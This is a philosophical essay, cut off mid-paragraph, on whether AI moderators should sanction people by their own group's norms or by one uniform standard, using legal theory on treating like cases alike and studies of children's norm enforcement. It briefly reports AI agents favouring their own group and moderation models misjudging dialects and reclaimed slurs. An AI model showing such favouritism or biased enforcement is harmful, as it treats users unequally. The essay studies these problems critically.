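# Group-relative sanctioning by AI and the problem of unequal treatment

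## What it means for an AI to sanction people by their own group's norms

Group-relative sanctioning means responding to a violation according to the norms of the violator's own group, so two people who do the same thing may be treated differently. Uniform sanctioning holds everyone to one standard. Judges and teachers have long had to choose between the two. The choice now also arises for AI systems, because they refuse requests, remove posts, suspend accounts and advise courts, and a single system often deals with people who live under very different norms.

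### Norms, sanctions and enforcers

A norm is a shared standard of acceptable behaviour, backed by sanctions. A sanction is an unwelcome response to a violation, ranging from a rebuke to a prison sentence. An enforcer is whoever decides on the sanction or carries it out.

These definitions follow *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), except that the paper also counts approval as a sanction, while this section uses the word in its narrower and more common sense, for disapproval only. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. For example, English speakers say "hello" when they answer the phone because others do, and if everyone else switched to another word, they would have reason to switch too. A convention's scope is the set of people who reproduce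 it, which may be two friends or a whole society. Disapproval can also be conventional. There is a norm against an act when many people who do not know one another condemn it in the same situation because the people around them do. More exactly, choosing *a* over *a′* in context *c* is normative when at least one convention of generic (roughly, society-wide) scope encourages *a* or discourages *a′* in that context.

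The theory also accounts for the effect of a sanction on people other than its target. Suppose an actor with memories *m* performs act *a* with probability p(*a* | *m*). Add to those memories a record of someone meeting with disapproval for *a*, and call the result *m′*. Leaving aside the terms for what the actor currently observes, the actor is sensitive to that sanction if

p(*a* | *m′*) < p(*a* | *m*).

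The inequality doesn't require the actor to have received the rebuke; hearing gossip about a stranger's rebuke is enough. So when a moderator removes a post from a public forum, everyone who hears of it learns something about what the forum tolerates. If the moderator leaves up an identical post by someone else, bystanders will be confused about what is tolerated unless they can see why the cases differ.

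On this account, a norm belongs to a population, so an act can break a norm in one population but not in another. Leibo and colleagues use "norm" only for patterns that extend across much of a society. Group-relative sanctioning needs a looser definition, under which a religious community or a large online forum can have its own norms. A group *g* is then a set of people, mostly strangers to one another, who reproduce the same pattern of sanctioning. This definition does not include ancestry or nationality, though an enforcer may well use them to guess which group someone belongs to.

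What counts as a sanction also depends on convention. Leibo and colleagues describe how the anthropologist Briggs, while living with Inuit people in northern Canada, misunderstood repeated warnings against showing emotion in public, so her hosts had to use stronger and stronger ones. A polite automated warning could be misunderstood in the same way. Leibo and colleagues expect such failures to be fairly rare, since signs of disapproval are usually shared more widely than any particular norm.

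Enforcing a norm involves several jobs, and an AI system need not do all of them. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that notices an act covered by a norm, an evaluator that decides whether the act violates the norm and which sanction should follow, and an executor that applies the sanction. Often one program detects the act, a person evaluates it and another program applies the sanction.

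### The sanctions AI systems impose or recommend

In 2024, Leibo and colleagues wrote that AI systems were already sanctioning their users, but their examples were mild. A chatbot might explain a norm, chide a user who asks how to cheat in an exam, or decline to answer. They claimed only that a refusal may feel like a sanction to some users.

The current list of sanctions is longer and harsher. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would refuse to reconstruct past mass attacks for any user (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026). It could also end a conversation automatically when a user seemed to be fixating on violence, and the company might pause the account after several such endings. OpenAI had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Two weeks later, OpenAI added warning screens for users who ask for material that sexualises children. It also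 suspends their accounts for 24 hours, and repeat offenders risk losing them permanently (Technopolis News, *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings*, 2026). OpenAI also released a classifier that scores unfamiliar images for signs of abuse, and human reviewers use the scores to decide what to look at.

A feature that lets an AI end conversations can have a purpose other than sanctioning users. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) explains that the company let those models leave persistently abusive conversations mainly as part of exploratory work on the possible welfare of AI systems. A user whose chat closes may not notice the difference between this and a sanction.

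Social media platforms usually sanction people by removing their content, and automated tools find much of what is removed. In criminal courts, software advises the judge. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges may consult COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, when sentencing, as long as the score is not the deciding factor. In 2020, courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak began using a program that recommends a sentence.

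AI systems also sanction one another. *MoltNet* (2026) studied MoltBook, a social network whose members are AI agents. It found recurring posting patterns stable enough to count as local norms in 130 of 189 communities, and agents objected in words when a post broke these norms. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), each agent may report another for violating norms, with a notice that reports can lead to a ban.

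OpenAI's heaviest sanctions in this list are for conduct that hardly any community tolerates, so it makes little difference whose norms the enforcer uses. The choice of norms matters for rude words, jokes, dress, religious talk and many other things communities disagree about.

### Four standards and one word

Suppose two users of a global forum direct the same word at a third person. The word is friendly teasing in the first user's community but an insult in the second's. An AI moderator must respond to both posts.

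Cases close to this one are common. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) examines reclaimed slurs, words that outsiders have used to demean a group and that some of its members now use among themselves to show solidarity. The same word can be a greeting or an attack, and current moderation tools largely fail to distinguish the two.

The moderator can judge the two posts by its own norms, the violator's, the victim's or the venue's. Venue norms are those of the place, forum or jurisdiction where the act occurs, and they apply to everyone who acts there.

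| Standard | What the moderator asks | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer's own norms | Does the word break the norms that training and company policy gave the moderator? | Sanction if yes | Sanction if yes |
| Violator's norms | Does the word break the norms of the speaker's community? | No sanction | Sanction |
| Victim's norms | Is the word an insult in the community of the person who received it? | Sanction if yes | Sanction if yes |
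| Venue norm | Does the word break the forum's rules? | Sanction if yes | Sanction if yes |

The AI treats the two users differently only if it judges each by the norms of their own group. Whether the word counts as acceptable may well vary among the other standards, but under any one of them the result is the same for both users.

An AI moderator can apply its own norms even if nobody chose them as the standard. *VASTU* (2026) tested whether language models recognise the posts that particular Reddit communities value, and found that general-purpose models fell back on a generic idea of quality. For instance, they marked posts down for profanity in a way that did not match how the communities behaved. Chance and colleagues found something similar in Perspective API, an automated tool that scores text for toxicity. They asked members of the affected communities whether they would report each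 post if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would report it if the author did not. For two of the three slurs studied, the tool's scores were closer to the answers about outsiders.

An AI that applies the victim's norms judges a word mainly by how the victim received it. It treats our two users alike, but it can treat two posts by the same speaker differently if they use the word to people from different communities. Speakers also have to know the norms of whoever is listening, which is hard on a global forum.

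One practical advantage of venue norms is that a forum can publish them. *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (2025) recommends that gaming platforms let each community write its own moderation policy while keeping core safety protections everywhere. Leibo and colleagues imagine a similar arrangement for AI in general, in which each community runs a model tuned to its own sense of what is appropriate. Users would choose which communities to join, so the model would not need data on anyone's race or religion. But Leibo and colleagues doubt that people could move freely between communities where they have strong social ties. When a community has a forum to itself, the venue's norm and the violator's norm are the same, so the choice between them matters only on forums that many communities share.

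### The two rules

The contrast between uniform and group-relative sanctioning comes down to what the enforcer takes into account:

- Uniform sanctioning: response = *f*(act, culpability)
- Group-relative sanctioning: response = *f*(act, culpability, norms of *g*)

Here *g* is the violator's group, and culpability is how much the violator is to blame, which depends on what they knew, intended and could have done. Ordinary people pay close attention to culpability. Leibo and colleagues cite a study of the Turkana, herders in north-west Kenya. In the study, the Turkana endorsed sanctions such as criticism or refusing to lend an animal significantly more often against a warrior who fled a fight than against one who lacked skill.

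*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) contains a nearly minimal example of a uniform rule. Simulated agents move around a grid and eat berries. A function *R* labels each type of berry as permitted or forbidden. An agent that eats a forbidden berry looks a different colour to the others, who can then fire a beam that takes 35 points from it. *R* depends only on the berry, not on who ate it or why. To make the rule group-relative, the designers would have to give *R* a second argument, so that the same berry could be forbidden to one agent and permitted to another. The judge model in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* is also uniform, because its instructions restrict it to the listed norms and the agent's recent actions.

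Both automated systems and human moderators flag posts in African American English as offensive more often than other posts. Leibo and colleagues suggest that prompting moderators to consider the likely race of the people talking could reduce this disparity. But they add that a model with access to data about race can very easily learn to discriminate.

A uniform rule and a group-relative rule differ only when users are equally culpable. Suppose the first user meant to be friendly and had no idea that anyone could take the word badly. A uniform rule already excuses that user, or goes easier, because it takes culpability into account, and the community's norms are evidence of what the user meant. Now suppose both users knew that the third person would feel insulted, and posted anyway. A uniform rule has to treat them identically, while a group-relative rule may still spare the first user because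 the word is acceptable where that user comes from. Whether that reason is good enough depends on which differences are relevant under the principle of treating like cases alike.

Using the extra input also assumes that group *g* has a settled norm. Chance and colleagues had 21 people annotate posts containing a slur that their own community had reclaimed, with 100 posts for each of three slurs. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The scores were 0.06, 0.15 and 0.21. The sample was small and came from networks of AI researchers, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, agreement this low suggests that for some words the group has no settled norm.

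### Where a group's norms can enter

An enforcer that consults the norms of *g* can use them to decide whether a violation occurred at all, in which case the first user has done nothing wrong. It can use them to decide how serious the violation was, so that the first user broke the forum's rule but only in a small way. Or it can use them only to choose its response, for example by sending the first user a short explanation and suspending the second for a day.

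The person who complained has reason to care whether the moderator finds no violation or finds one and responds gently, because the first tells them they had nothing to complain about, while the second upholds their complaint. Yan and colleagues built a programming language that separates deciding whether a violation occurred from deciding how to respond. In their example, if an agent called Alice fails to complete a task within three seconds, the program records the obligation as unfulfilled whatever her excuse, but fines her only if she is not in an emergency. A designer could replace the emergency condition with a group's norms, so that those norms affect the penalty but not whether a violation is recorded.

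Judging people by their own group's norms can also lead to harsher sanctions. A remark that breaks no forum rule may be a grave insult in the speaker's own community, and a moderator that applied that community's norms consistently would have to sanction it. A moderator that lets group norms reduce a sanction but never increase it is following a different rule, which would need a separate argument.

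### What group-relative sanctioning is not

Under the October 2026 rules, ChatGPT withholds practical information about weapons from teenagers even when nothing suggests violent intent. This rule treats people differently by group, but it is not based on teenagers' own norms.

Unlike group-relative sanctioning, in-group favouritism means treating members of the enforcer's own group better. One way to tell the two apart is to replace the moderator with one from the other user's community. Favouritism would then help the other user, while a group-relative rule would lead to the same decisions as before. Favouritism also does not require the groups to have different norms. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) found it in most of the AI models tested, using teams with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold.

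A system can also know a lot about cultures without sanctioning group-relatively. A moderator may understand what the word means in both communities and still apply the forum's rule to both users, which is uniform sanctioning. It may also sanction group-relatively while knowing little, by adjusting its response to a stereotype of a user's supposed community. Applying a group-relative rule requires group attribution, which means deciding which group this particular user belongs to, and knowledge of cultures does not settle that. Leibo and colleagues point out that a chatbot usually does not know who its user is or why they are asking. The moderator on the global forum may have only two usernames and one word as evidence.

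## What "treat like cases alike" requires

Someone who objects to sparing the first user and suspending the second will probably appeal to the principle of treating like cases alike, since both users sent the same word to the same person. But a defender of group-relative sanctioning can appeal to it too, arguing that the cases are not alike because only the second user broke the norms of their own community.

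### A formula and a criterion

Writers usually trace the principle to Aristotle. In book five of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle holds that a just distribution gives people shares in proportion to their merit. For two people A and B,

share of A / share of B = merit of A / merit of B.

Aristotle holds that people of equal merit should receive equal shares. He adds that people agree shares should be proportional to merit but disagree about what counts as merit: democrats look to free birth, oligarchs to wealth and aristocrats to virtue. *Concept, Principle, and Norm*, an article on equality before the law, doubts that Aristotle held the modern principle of treating like cases alike, because the passage seems to be about allocating goods by desert. The two ideas are at least closely related. *Should Like Cases Be Decided Alike?* (Johnson and Jordan 2025) derives Aristotle's proportion from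 the like-cases principle.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), divided the idea into two parts. One part is constant, the precept "Treat like cases alike". The other is a criterion for deciding which cases are alike, and it varies with the purpose at hand. Write *r*(A) for the facts about case A that the criterion picks out, and *s*(A) for the response to A. The formal part is then

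if *r*(A) = *r*(B), then *s*(A) = *s*(B).

The substantive part is the choice of *r*. Hart thought we also need a second precept, to treat different cases differently.

*Concept, Principle, and Norm* shows how much depends on *r* with the example of a court that gives everyone with a property P a sentence 25% longer than it gives everyone else. If P is premeditation, and premeditation deserves that much extra, the court has respected equality. If P is having certain parents, the court has plainly violated it. The court treats P the same way in both cases, and only P's relevance changes. On our forum, P is belonging to a community in which the word is an insult.

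Both rules satisfy the formal part. For uniform sanctioning, *r* covers the act and culpability, and group-relative sanctioning adds the norms of the violator's group. Each rule gives the same response whenever its own inputs are the same, so the formula gives no reason to prefer one over the other. The formula alone can't even rule out favouritism, because any two posts differ in some respect, and a moderator who wanted to spare a friend could always find a difference afterwards.

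### Westen's argument that equality is empty

Westen, in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), concluded from considerations like these that lawyers and philosophers should stop arguing in terms of equality. Burton (1982), in *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*, a critical reply, lays out the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Equality means treating people who are alike in the same way.
2. "Alike" can't mean alike in every respect. No two people are, so the principle would never apply.
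3. It can't mean alike in some respect or other. Any two people are, so the principle would require identical treatment for everyone.
4. It must therefore mean alike in a morally relevant respect.
5. Moral likeness isn't a fact we can simply observe. To call two people morally alike, we must already have adopted a standard that prescribes some treatment for people like them.
6. Once we have the standard, it determines how to treat each person, and we have no need to compare them.
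7. So the principle tells us only to treat people alike under a rule when the rule already requires it, which is circular.

Suppose the forum's standard is to remove every post containing the word. The moderator checks each post separately, finds the word in both and removes them. The two users are treated equally, although the moderator never compared them. If the standard refers instead to the norms of each speaker's community, the moderator leaves the first post up and removes the second, again without comparing anyone. Westen thought talk of equality was harmful as well as superfluous, because it distracts people from the standard and leads them into errors of logic.

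This diagnosis of our example seems right to me. The two sides agree that like cases deserve like responses, but they disagree about the standard. But Westen's stronger claim, that equality adds nothing once we have a standard, depends on step 6.

Burton attacks that step by asking how anyone applies a standard. The US Constitution protects freedom of speech, but its wording doesn't settle whether that protection covers hanging the Governor in effigy. A court has to ask whether the act is more like criticising the Governor in a public speech or more like hanging the actual Governor. Judgments of likeness are therefore part of applying the rule. Burton argues that if depending on an outside standard makes equality empty, it makes rules empty too, and since we can't do without rules, we should reject Westen's method of analysis.

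An AI moderator told to remove "insults" is in much the same position as Burton's court. It has to compare a friendly use of an insulting word with posts that more clearly are or aren't insults. I think Burton shows that comparison is harder to eliminate than Westen supposed. It is less clear that equality can therefore serve as a guide, because the moderator still needs some view of what the ban is for before it can tell which comparisons matter.

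### When the earlier decision was a mistake

Step 6 also assumes that the enforcer gets every case right. The law professor Kent Greenawalt challenged this assumption in a reply to Westen, which Hellman (2014) discusses in *Equality Under the Law*, an early workshop draft. In the example, identical twins with identical backgrounds each commit a burglary and are equally to blame, but it is unclear whether the right punishment is probation or prison. One judge gives the first twin probation. The second twin's judge believes that both belong in prison.

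If Westen is right, the second judge should apply the standard they think correct and send the second twin to prison. Greenawalt thinks the judge has a reason to choose probation just because the first twin received it. Hellman agrees and infers that the principle isn't empty. The judge's view of the proper punishment favours prison, so the reason for probation must come from equality.

*Concept, Principle, and Norm* argues more generally that equal treatment and correct treatment can each occur without the other. A court that gives everyone the same unjust sentence treats like cases alike but decides every case wrongly. If a court decides one case correctly after a long run of mistakes, it treats that defendant unlike the others. Treating like cases alike is therefore not the same as applying the law correctly. The article formulates the principle as a *pro tanto* reason, one that has some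 weight but can be outweighed. The reason to give a particular response grows stronger as the share of like cases that received it rises.

After showing that the principle has content, the article argues that it is false. Its example is a court that treats everyone unjustly but consistently, and then by accident handles one case as it should. Nobody notices, and nobody ends up better or worse off than they would have been otherwise. The article claims that the court had no reason at all to treat this defendant as unjustly as the rest. It concedes that some readers may have the opposite intuition, as one of its anonymous reviewers did.

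I think the twins are weaker evidence for equality than they first appear, because the possible mistake was a lenient one. If the first twin had clearly deserved probation but went to prison by mistake, hardly anyone would see this as a reason to imprison the second twin. The obvious thing to do would be to release the first. In the original version, a second twin sent to prison would suffer more than someone who behaved no better, and would know it. That is a real complaint, but we can explain it without supposing that sameness matters for its own sake. The second judge also has a more ordinary reason to hesitate, because when the right sentence is unclear, the first judge's choice of probation is some evidence for probation.

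The same asymmetry applies to the forum. If the moderator wrongly removed a harmless post last week, it should restore that post rather than remove the next harmless one. If it wrongly left an insult up, a user who then posts the same insult has a better case for leniency, especially if the earlier post led them to think the forum allowed it.

Even if equal treatment has no value in itself, enforcers may have good practical reasons to compare cases. *Concept, Principle, and Norm* offers three. Following earlier decisions saves time, draws on the judgment of many previous decision-makers, and gives an unconsciously biased judge an outside check on their reasoning. The second reason relies on a version of Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a group is more likely to be right than any one of its members if each member is more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one.

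That benefit mostly disappears when an AI moderator follows its own past decisions. The theorem needs errors that are reasonably independent, and a model that misreads a dialect today probably misread it the same way in its earlier decisions. Checking for bias is more promising, as long as the model doesn't choose the comparison cases itself. The article acknowledges that a biased court may also be biased about which cases are alike.

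### Decisions that reasons leave open

Strauss (2002) asked a more basic question in the title of a working paper, *Must Like Cases Be Treated Alike?* Marmor (2004) gave a qualified answer in *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?* Marmor argues that the principle matters only when good reasons don't fully determine a decision, because when they do, they already produce the same result in like cases.

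Sentencing is the clearest example. Suppose that any sentence from 8 to 12 years would be proportionate for a certain armed robbery, and nothing favours one figure in the range over another. One robber gets 10 years, and another, whose case is the same in every relevant respect, gets 12. The second robber can't call 12 years excessive, but may still feel unfairly treated. A similar problem arises when a court must choose between values that can't be ranked against each other, or apply a vague word such as "dishonest" to a borderline case.

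Marmor considers two arguments for following the earlier decision in such cases. The first is that uniform decisions reassure people that the judge wasn't prejudiced against them. But published reasons and appeals may do this better, and a prejudiced judge can nearly always find some way to distinguish the new case. The second is that uniformity makes decisions predictable. Predictability matters a great deal for taxes, which people need to plan around, and much less for robbery, where there is no reason to help anyone calculate the punishment in advance. Against uniformity, Marmor points out that courts can learn from trying different answers, and that different populations may reasonably prefer different ones. Marmor reaches no general verdict and thinks none should be expected.

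An AI moderator can suspend every first offender for the same 24 hours with almost no drawback, so little outweighs the second user's complaint about getting 48. Marmor's worry that uniformity would deprive judges of the discretion they need therefore has less force here. Marmor's point about different populations has more force when a moderator must decide whether a borderline word counts as an insult. Even then, it supports different answers in two forums more directly than different standards for two users of one forum.

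### Rules that ignore relevant differences

The legal theorist Frederick Schauer rejects an assumption I have made so far, that an enforcer should respond to a difference once we know it is relevant. *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* argues that precedent, the practice by which courts follow earlier decisions, is mostly a matter of treating *unlike* cases alike. Two cases are hardly ever identical, so a court that follows a precedent deems the differences irrelevant for that purpose, and it may do so even when they matter. Justice Potter Stewart, for example, dissented when the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on contraception in *Griswold v. Connecticut*. In *Roe v. Wade* he nevertheless accepted *Griswold* as binding and joined the majority on abortion, despite the obvious differences between abortion and contraception.

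Schauer thinks that courts benefit from suppressing differences in this way, because their decisions become more stable and predictable, individual judges have less room to follow their own preferences, and the law becomes more coherent. Pass/fail grading similarly gives an excellent student and a barely adequate one the same mark. In an earlier book, which Hellman quotes, Schauer goes further and says that treating unlike cases alike is central to equality.

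Hellman accepts only part of this. If the minimum driving age is sixteen because younger people tend to be immature, an immature seventeen-year-old can get a licence but a mature fifteen-year-old can't. The law treats everyone over sixteen the same, but it also treats two equally mature people differently, even though it is meant to track maturity. We could replace the rule with a vaguer standard, as when a state replaces a 65-mile-an-hour speed limit with an instruction to drive safely. Police officers would then have to decide what counts as safe, and they might decide differently for drivers of different races. Hellman concludes that lawmakers can exchange one inequality for another but can't get rid of them all.

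Whether rules or flexible standards work better depends on the setting. Hessick (2025), in *Equality and Justice*, argues that criminal sentencing needs flexible standards because the relevant facts seldom recur in the same combination, and rules written in advance will always omit some of them. Forum moderation has more repetition and lower stakes, which makes rules more attractive, but the meaning of many posts depends on who is speaking to whom.

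A flat ban on the word in our example is a rule of Schauer's kind. The forum's moderators may know that the first user meant to be friendly and the second didn't, and still remove both posts because they would make too many mistakes if they tried to judge intent in general. So a defender of group-relative sanctioning has to show that group norms are a relevant difference, and that responding to them would do more good than harm once we count the errors, the openings for bias and the loss of predictability.

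### Equal rules and equal application

A complaint about inequality can be about a rule's content or about how an enforcer applies the rule. *Concept, Principle, and Norm* calls the first issue equality *in* the law and the second equality *before* the law. South Africa under apartheid violated equality in the law by writing racial distinctions into its statutes. A judge whose racial prejudice affects how they apply a neutral statute violates equality before the law.

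The same pair of moderation decisions can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose the forum has published a group-relative rule, and the moderator follows it by sparing the first user and suspending the second. The moderator has applied the rule equally, and anyone who objects must object to the rule itself. If the forum had published a uniform ban instead, a moderator that made the same two decisions would have applied the ban unequally, even if a group-relative rule would have been wiser. An AI system that quietly adjusts for culture under a policy that doesn't mention it is therefore open to a fair complaint, whatever the merits of the adjustment.

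Hessick describes a taxonomy of unequal application from an unpublished manuscript by the criminal law scholar Dan Markel. Discriminatory decisions rest on race or another protected characteristic. Arbitrary ones rest on a reason unrelated to the case, such as the defendant's name. Random ones rest on something like a coin flip. An AI moderator could make any of these mistakes. It might suspend the second user because the post is in a dialect associated with a racial minority, or because the username resembles that of a known troll. It might also suspend the user because language models usually select their words partly by chance, and this run came out differently from the last. That mistake involves no prejudice, but the suspended user still has no explanation for the difference.

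A uniform ban on the word, applied without error, will fall hardest on the community that uses the word in friendship. Hellman recalls Anatole France's remark that the law forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. The uneven burden is no evidence that the moderator misapplied the ban, though it is a good reason to ask whether the ban ignores something it shouldn't. Equal suspension rates don't show that the moderator applied the ban correctly either, since a moderator could suspend the same share of users from each community and still be wrong about which individuals deserved it.

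### What the forum still owes its users

The two sides disagree about whether group norms are relevant to our two users' cases, so neither can win by citing the principle that like cases should be treated alike. They have to argue about fair notice, blame and harm to victims, though the principle still constrains whichever side wins.

The forum has to state its criterion before the moderator applies it. Otherwise nobody can check for consistency, because the moderator can always find some difference between two posts to justify the outcome. "We take culture into account" is too vague. A usable criterion would specify what counts as a community, what evidence shows that it accepts the word, and whether its acceptance cancels the violation or only softens the response. It can leave room for judgment, as Hessick would want, but users should be able to tell what the moderator is judging.

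The criterion must also cover every group. If a norm in the first user's community can make the word acceptable, the same norm can do so in any other community, including one that the forum's owners dislike or have never heard of. If the owners consult the norms of large, well-documented communities and hold everyone else to the default, they treat like cases differently. They might defend this on the ground that they lack reliable evidence about small communities, but then they should say so and accept such evidence when someone offers it.

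Finally, the moderator should give reasons for its decisions. Markel thought that equal treatment required this of officials, because without a stated reason nobody can tell a relevant distinction from a whim. A stated reason also commits the forum in later cases. Suppose it tells the second user that it spared the first because the word is acceptable in the first user's community. A third user might then point out that a demeaning remark about women is acceptable in theirs. The forum must either spare the third user too or name a further difference, perhaps that the remark wrongs its target in a way the friendly word doesn't, and apply it to everyone. Johnson and Jordan warn that the like-cases principle, taken seriously, determines the outcome of far more cases than most of its supporters would want, often in ways they would reject. A forum that adopts group-relative sanctioning for one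 harmless word should expect to face such cases soon.

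## Reasons for and against judging people by their own group's norms

People offer four main reasons for treating the forum's two users differently. The first user may not have known the rule. The word may mean something friendly when that user says it. The user may have found the rule hard to follow after growing up under other norms. Finally, the user's community may be entitled to set its own conventions. The first three reasons depend on facts about the individual, so each applies only to people for whom it is true, whereas a community's right to govern itself would cover every member.

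### Fair notice

Fair notice is a person's reasonable chance to know that a rule forbids an act before anyone sanctions them for it. The argument runs:

1. It is unfair to sanction people for breaking a rule they had no reasonable chance to know.
2. People who grew up under different norms often had no such chance.
3. So it is often unfair to sanction them for breaking the rule.

Step 1 is hard to deny for rules that nobody could work out alone. A newcomer can't guess that a forum bans a particular greeting, though anyone can guess that it bans posting a stranger's home address.

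Step 2 is true of some people and false of others. The first user may have joined yesterday, or may have spent five years on the forum and received two warnings about this word. The account's history is much better evidence of whether the user knows the rule than the user's community, which is weak evidence. A user from the majority culture who joined yesterday may not know the rule either, and deserves the same allowance. So the argument supports excusing anyone who doesn't know the rule until somebody explains it to them. Uniform sanctioning already includes that excuse as part of culpability.

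Fair notice also explains why group norms might reduce a sanction but not increase it. Users have no reason to expect a forum to enforce a norm that exists only in their own community, so a suspension for breaking it would come without notice.

### Meaning

1. A ban on insults is a ban on expressing contempt, whatever words a person uses.
2. A word that expresses contempt in one community may express affection in another.
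3. So two users who send the same word may have done different things, and perhaps only one of them insulted anybody.

This is probably the best of the four arguments, but it hardly depends on group-relative sanctioning, because the moderator applies the same rule to both users and finds that only one broke it.

Step 2 leaves out the recipient. If the third person shares the first user's convention, the message is friendly teasing. But if the third person doesn't share it and the first user knows this, the first user can't defend the message by saying that friends at home would have taken it as teasing. The message should be judged by what the speaker could reasonably expect this listener to understand. The argument therefore supports reading a post in context, using the norms of the speaker's community as one clue among several, along with the earlier conversation and the recipient's reply.

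The argument also gives little reason to apply a group's own norms to acts whose harm doesn't depend on interpretation. A victim of fraud, for example, loses money whatever the fraudster's community thinks of the deception.

### Upbringing and blame

1. People deserve less blame for breaking a rule when following it would have been unusually hard for them.
2. An upbringing under contrary norms can make a rule unusually hard to follow, even for someone who knows it.
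3. So people with such an upbringing deserve less blame and a lighter sanction.

Step 2 covers two very different situations. Someone who has used a word thousands of times may type it without thinking, and most people would go easy on that slip. Someone else may use the word deliberately because they learned from childhood that people like the recipient deserve contempt. That person could easily follow the rule but doesn't accept it. If such a conviction counted as an excuse, the most prejudiced users would get the most leniency.

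The argument also covers more people than its supporters usually have in mind. If a hard upbringing reduces blame, it should do so for someone who learned abusive language in a single violent household that belongs to no minority culture. The argument gives no reason to reduce blame for someone who was born into a community but grew up elsewhere, because here too group membership is only evidence about a person's history.

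Even when the argument succeeds, the act is still a violation. A moderator can remove the first user's post and shorten the suspension. Removal protects the recipient and doesn't require deciding how much the user is to blame.

### Communities that set their own conventions

1. A community may set its own conventions on matters that mainly concern its members.
2. An outsider who sanctions members for following those conventions overrides the community's decision.
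3. So outsiders should leave such conduct alone or judge it by the community's conventions.

This argument protects even members who knew the forum's rule and could easily have followed it. It is the only one of the four that supports treating equally culpable people differently.

Step 1 considerably limits the argument from self-government, however. Teasing between two members in their community's own channel concerns them, but if one of them sends the word to an outsider on a shared forum, it also concerns the outsider. The forum's users are a community too, and by the same reasoning they may set conventions for it. In shared spaces, self-government therefore tends to favour the venue norm. The argument makes a practical difference mainly when members of one community talk to each other in a public thread, where a moderator has some reason not to interfere.

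Deferring to a community may also mean deferring to leaders who approve of conduct that harms women or children within it, which would leave those members worse off. A defensible right of self-government must let people leave, and it must cover only conventions, such as how members greet each other. It can't extend to letting them rob strangers. The argument therefore needs a way to tell conventions from other norms.

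### How three-year-olds treat outsiders

Young children seem to make a distinction of this kind. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2012), in *Young children enforce social norms selectively depending on the violator's group affiliation*, tested 64 three-year-olds, with 16 in each of four conditions. Every child met an experimenter and a puppet called Max. The experimenter gave the child a bracelet like theirs and announced that all three were "Daxos". Half the children then watched Max misbehave, and the other half watched Henri, a puppet with a black bracelet and a French accent who introduced himself as a "Fendi" from far away.

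For half of each group, the puppet misbehaved by playing a game differently. The experimenter announced "We do it like this!" and, for example, used a suction cup to push a block across a board until it fell into a gutter. The puppet then tilted the board so that the block slid in, which worked just as well. For the other half, the puppet destroyed something. In one task, the experimenter drew a flower on a balloon and the puppet burst it. The experimenter had turned away to write, so any objection had to come from the child. Each child saw four such tasks, and the researchers counted the tasks in which the child protested.

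| Mean number of tasks with a protest, out of four | In-group puppet | Out-group puppet |
|---|---|---|
| Game rule broken | 1.81 | 0.56 |
| Property destroyed | 1.81 | 1.75 |
| Game rule broken, follow-up experiment | 2.06 | 0.75 |

When the puppet broke game rules, 13 of 16 children protested at least once against Max, but only 6 of 16 against Henri. When it destroyed property, 11 of 16 protested against each. In two warm-up tasks, a puppet made a practical mistake, such as pushing on the top of a music box instead of turning the crank. Children corrected Henri about as often as Max in these tasks, so they weren't simply shy of him.

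The follow-up experiment tested two other explanations for the gap in the game tasks. The word "we" might have excluded Henri, or his accent might have led children to think he hadn't understood. The gap remained with 32 new children when the experimenter said only "Look what I have here!" and the outsider spoke without an accent.

Schmidt and colleagues considered whether the children spared the outsider because he didn't know the rules, which would be a form of fair notice. They doubted it, because both puppets had watched the demonstrations, and in earlier studies children of this age corrected even ignorant players. They thought the children might have assumed that a game's rules apply only to members of the group that agreed on them, which is closer to the self-government argument. But the children only exempted the outsider from the Daxos' norm. A group-relative enforcer would also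 judge him by his own group's norms, which the experiment couldn't test because the children never learned how Fendis play.

The equal protests over property are weaker evidence than they look. Children's scores varied widely, and with 16 children in each condition, the published means and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of about −1.1 to 1.3 for the difference between the puppets. That interval just includes a gap as large as the one in the game tasks. The property also always belonged to the experimenter, a fellow Daxo, so some children may have been defending a member of their own group.

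Others doubt that such protests involve norms. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* suggests that children may protest because the puppet does something unexpected, which is unpleasant, and because they have learned that words like "No!" change what others do. Children might simply have expected a fellow Daxo to copy the experimenter more closely. That explanation would fit the game results, but it is less obvious why the two puppets would surprise children equally when they destroyed things.

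We also can't assume that people everywhere spare outsiders. Bownds (2022) reproduces the abstract of a study in which 376 children aged five to eight, from eight societies, often corrected a peer who seemed to be breaking the rules of a sorting game. This suggests that children in many places enforce conventions, but it doesn't show that they all exempt outsiders.

Even if the pattern is real and widespread, it wouldn't justify exempting outsiders from conventions, because people can have an early and natural tendency to act unfairly. In the same experiments, most children preferred Max to Henri, the outsider, when they chose who should play with a toy, unless Max had just destroyed things. If early appearance counted in favour of exempting outsiders, it would also count in favour of liking them less. The finding does give a reason to expect that many people would find it natural for a forum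 to excuse outsiders from its conventions.

### Favouritism in children's punishments

Children can also be harsher towards outsiders. The *Harvard Gazette*'s *Fighting unfairness* (2014) describes an experiment by Jillian Jordan, Katherine McAuliffe and Felix Warneken with 64 children aged six and eight. The researchers put each child on a blue or a yellow team, with party hats to match. The child then saw how another child had supposedly divided six sweets with a partner. The child could give up one of their own sweets to have the other two players' sweets thrown away.

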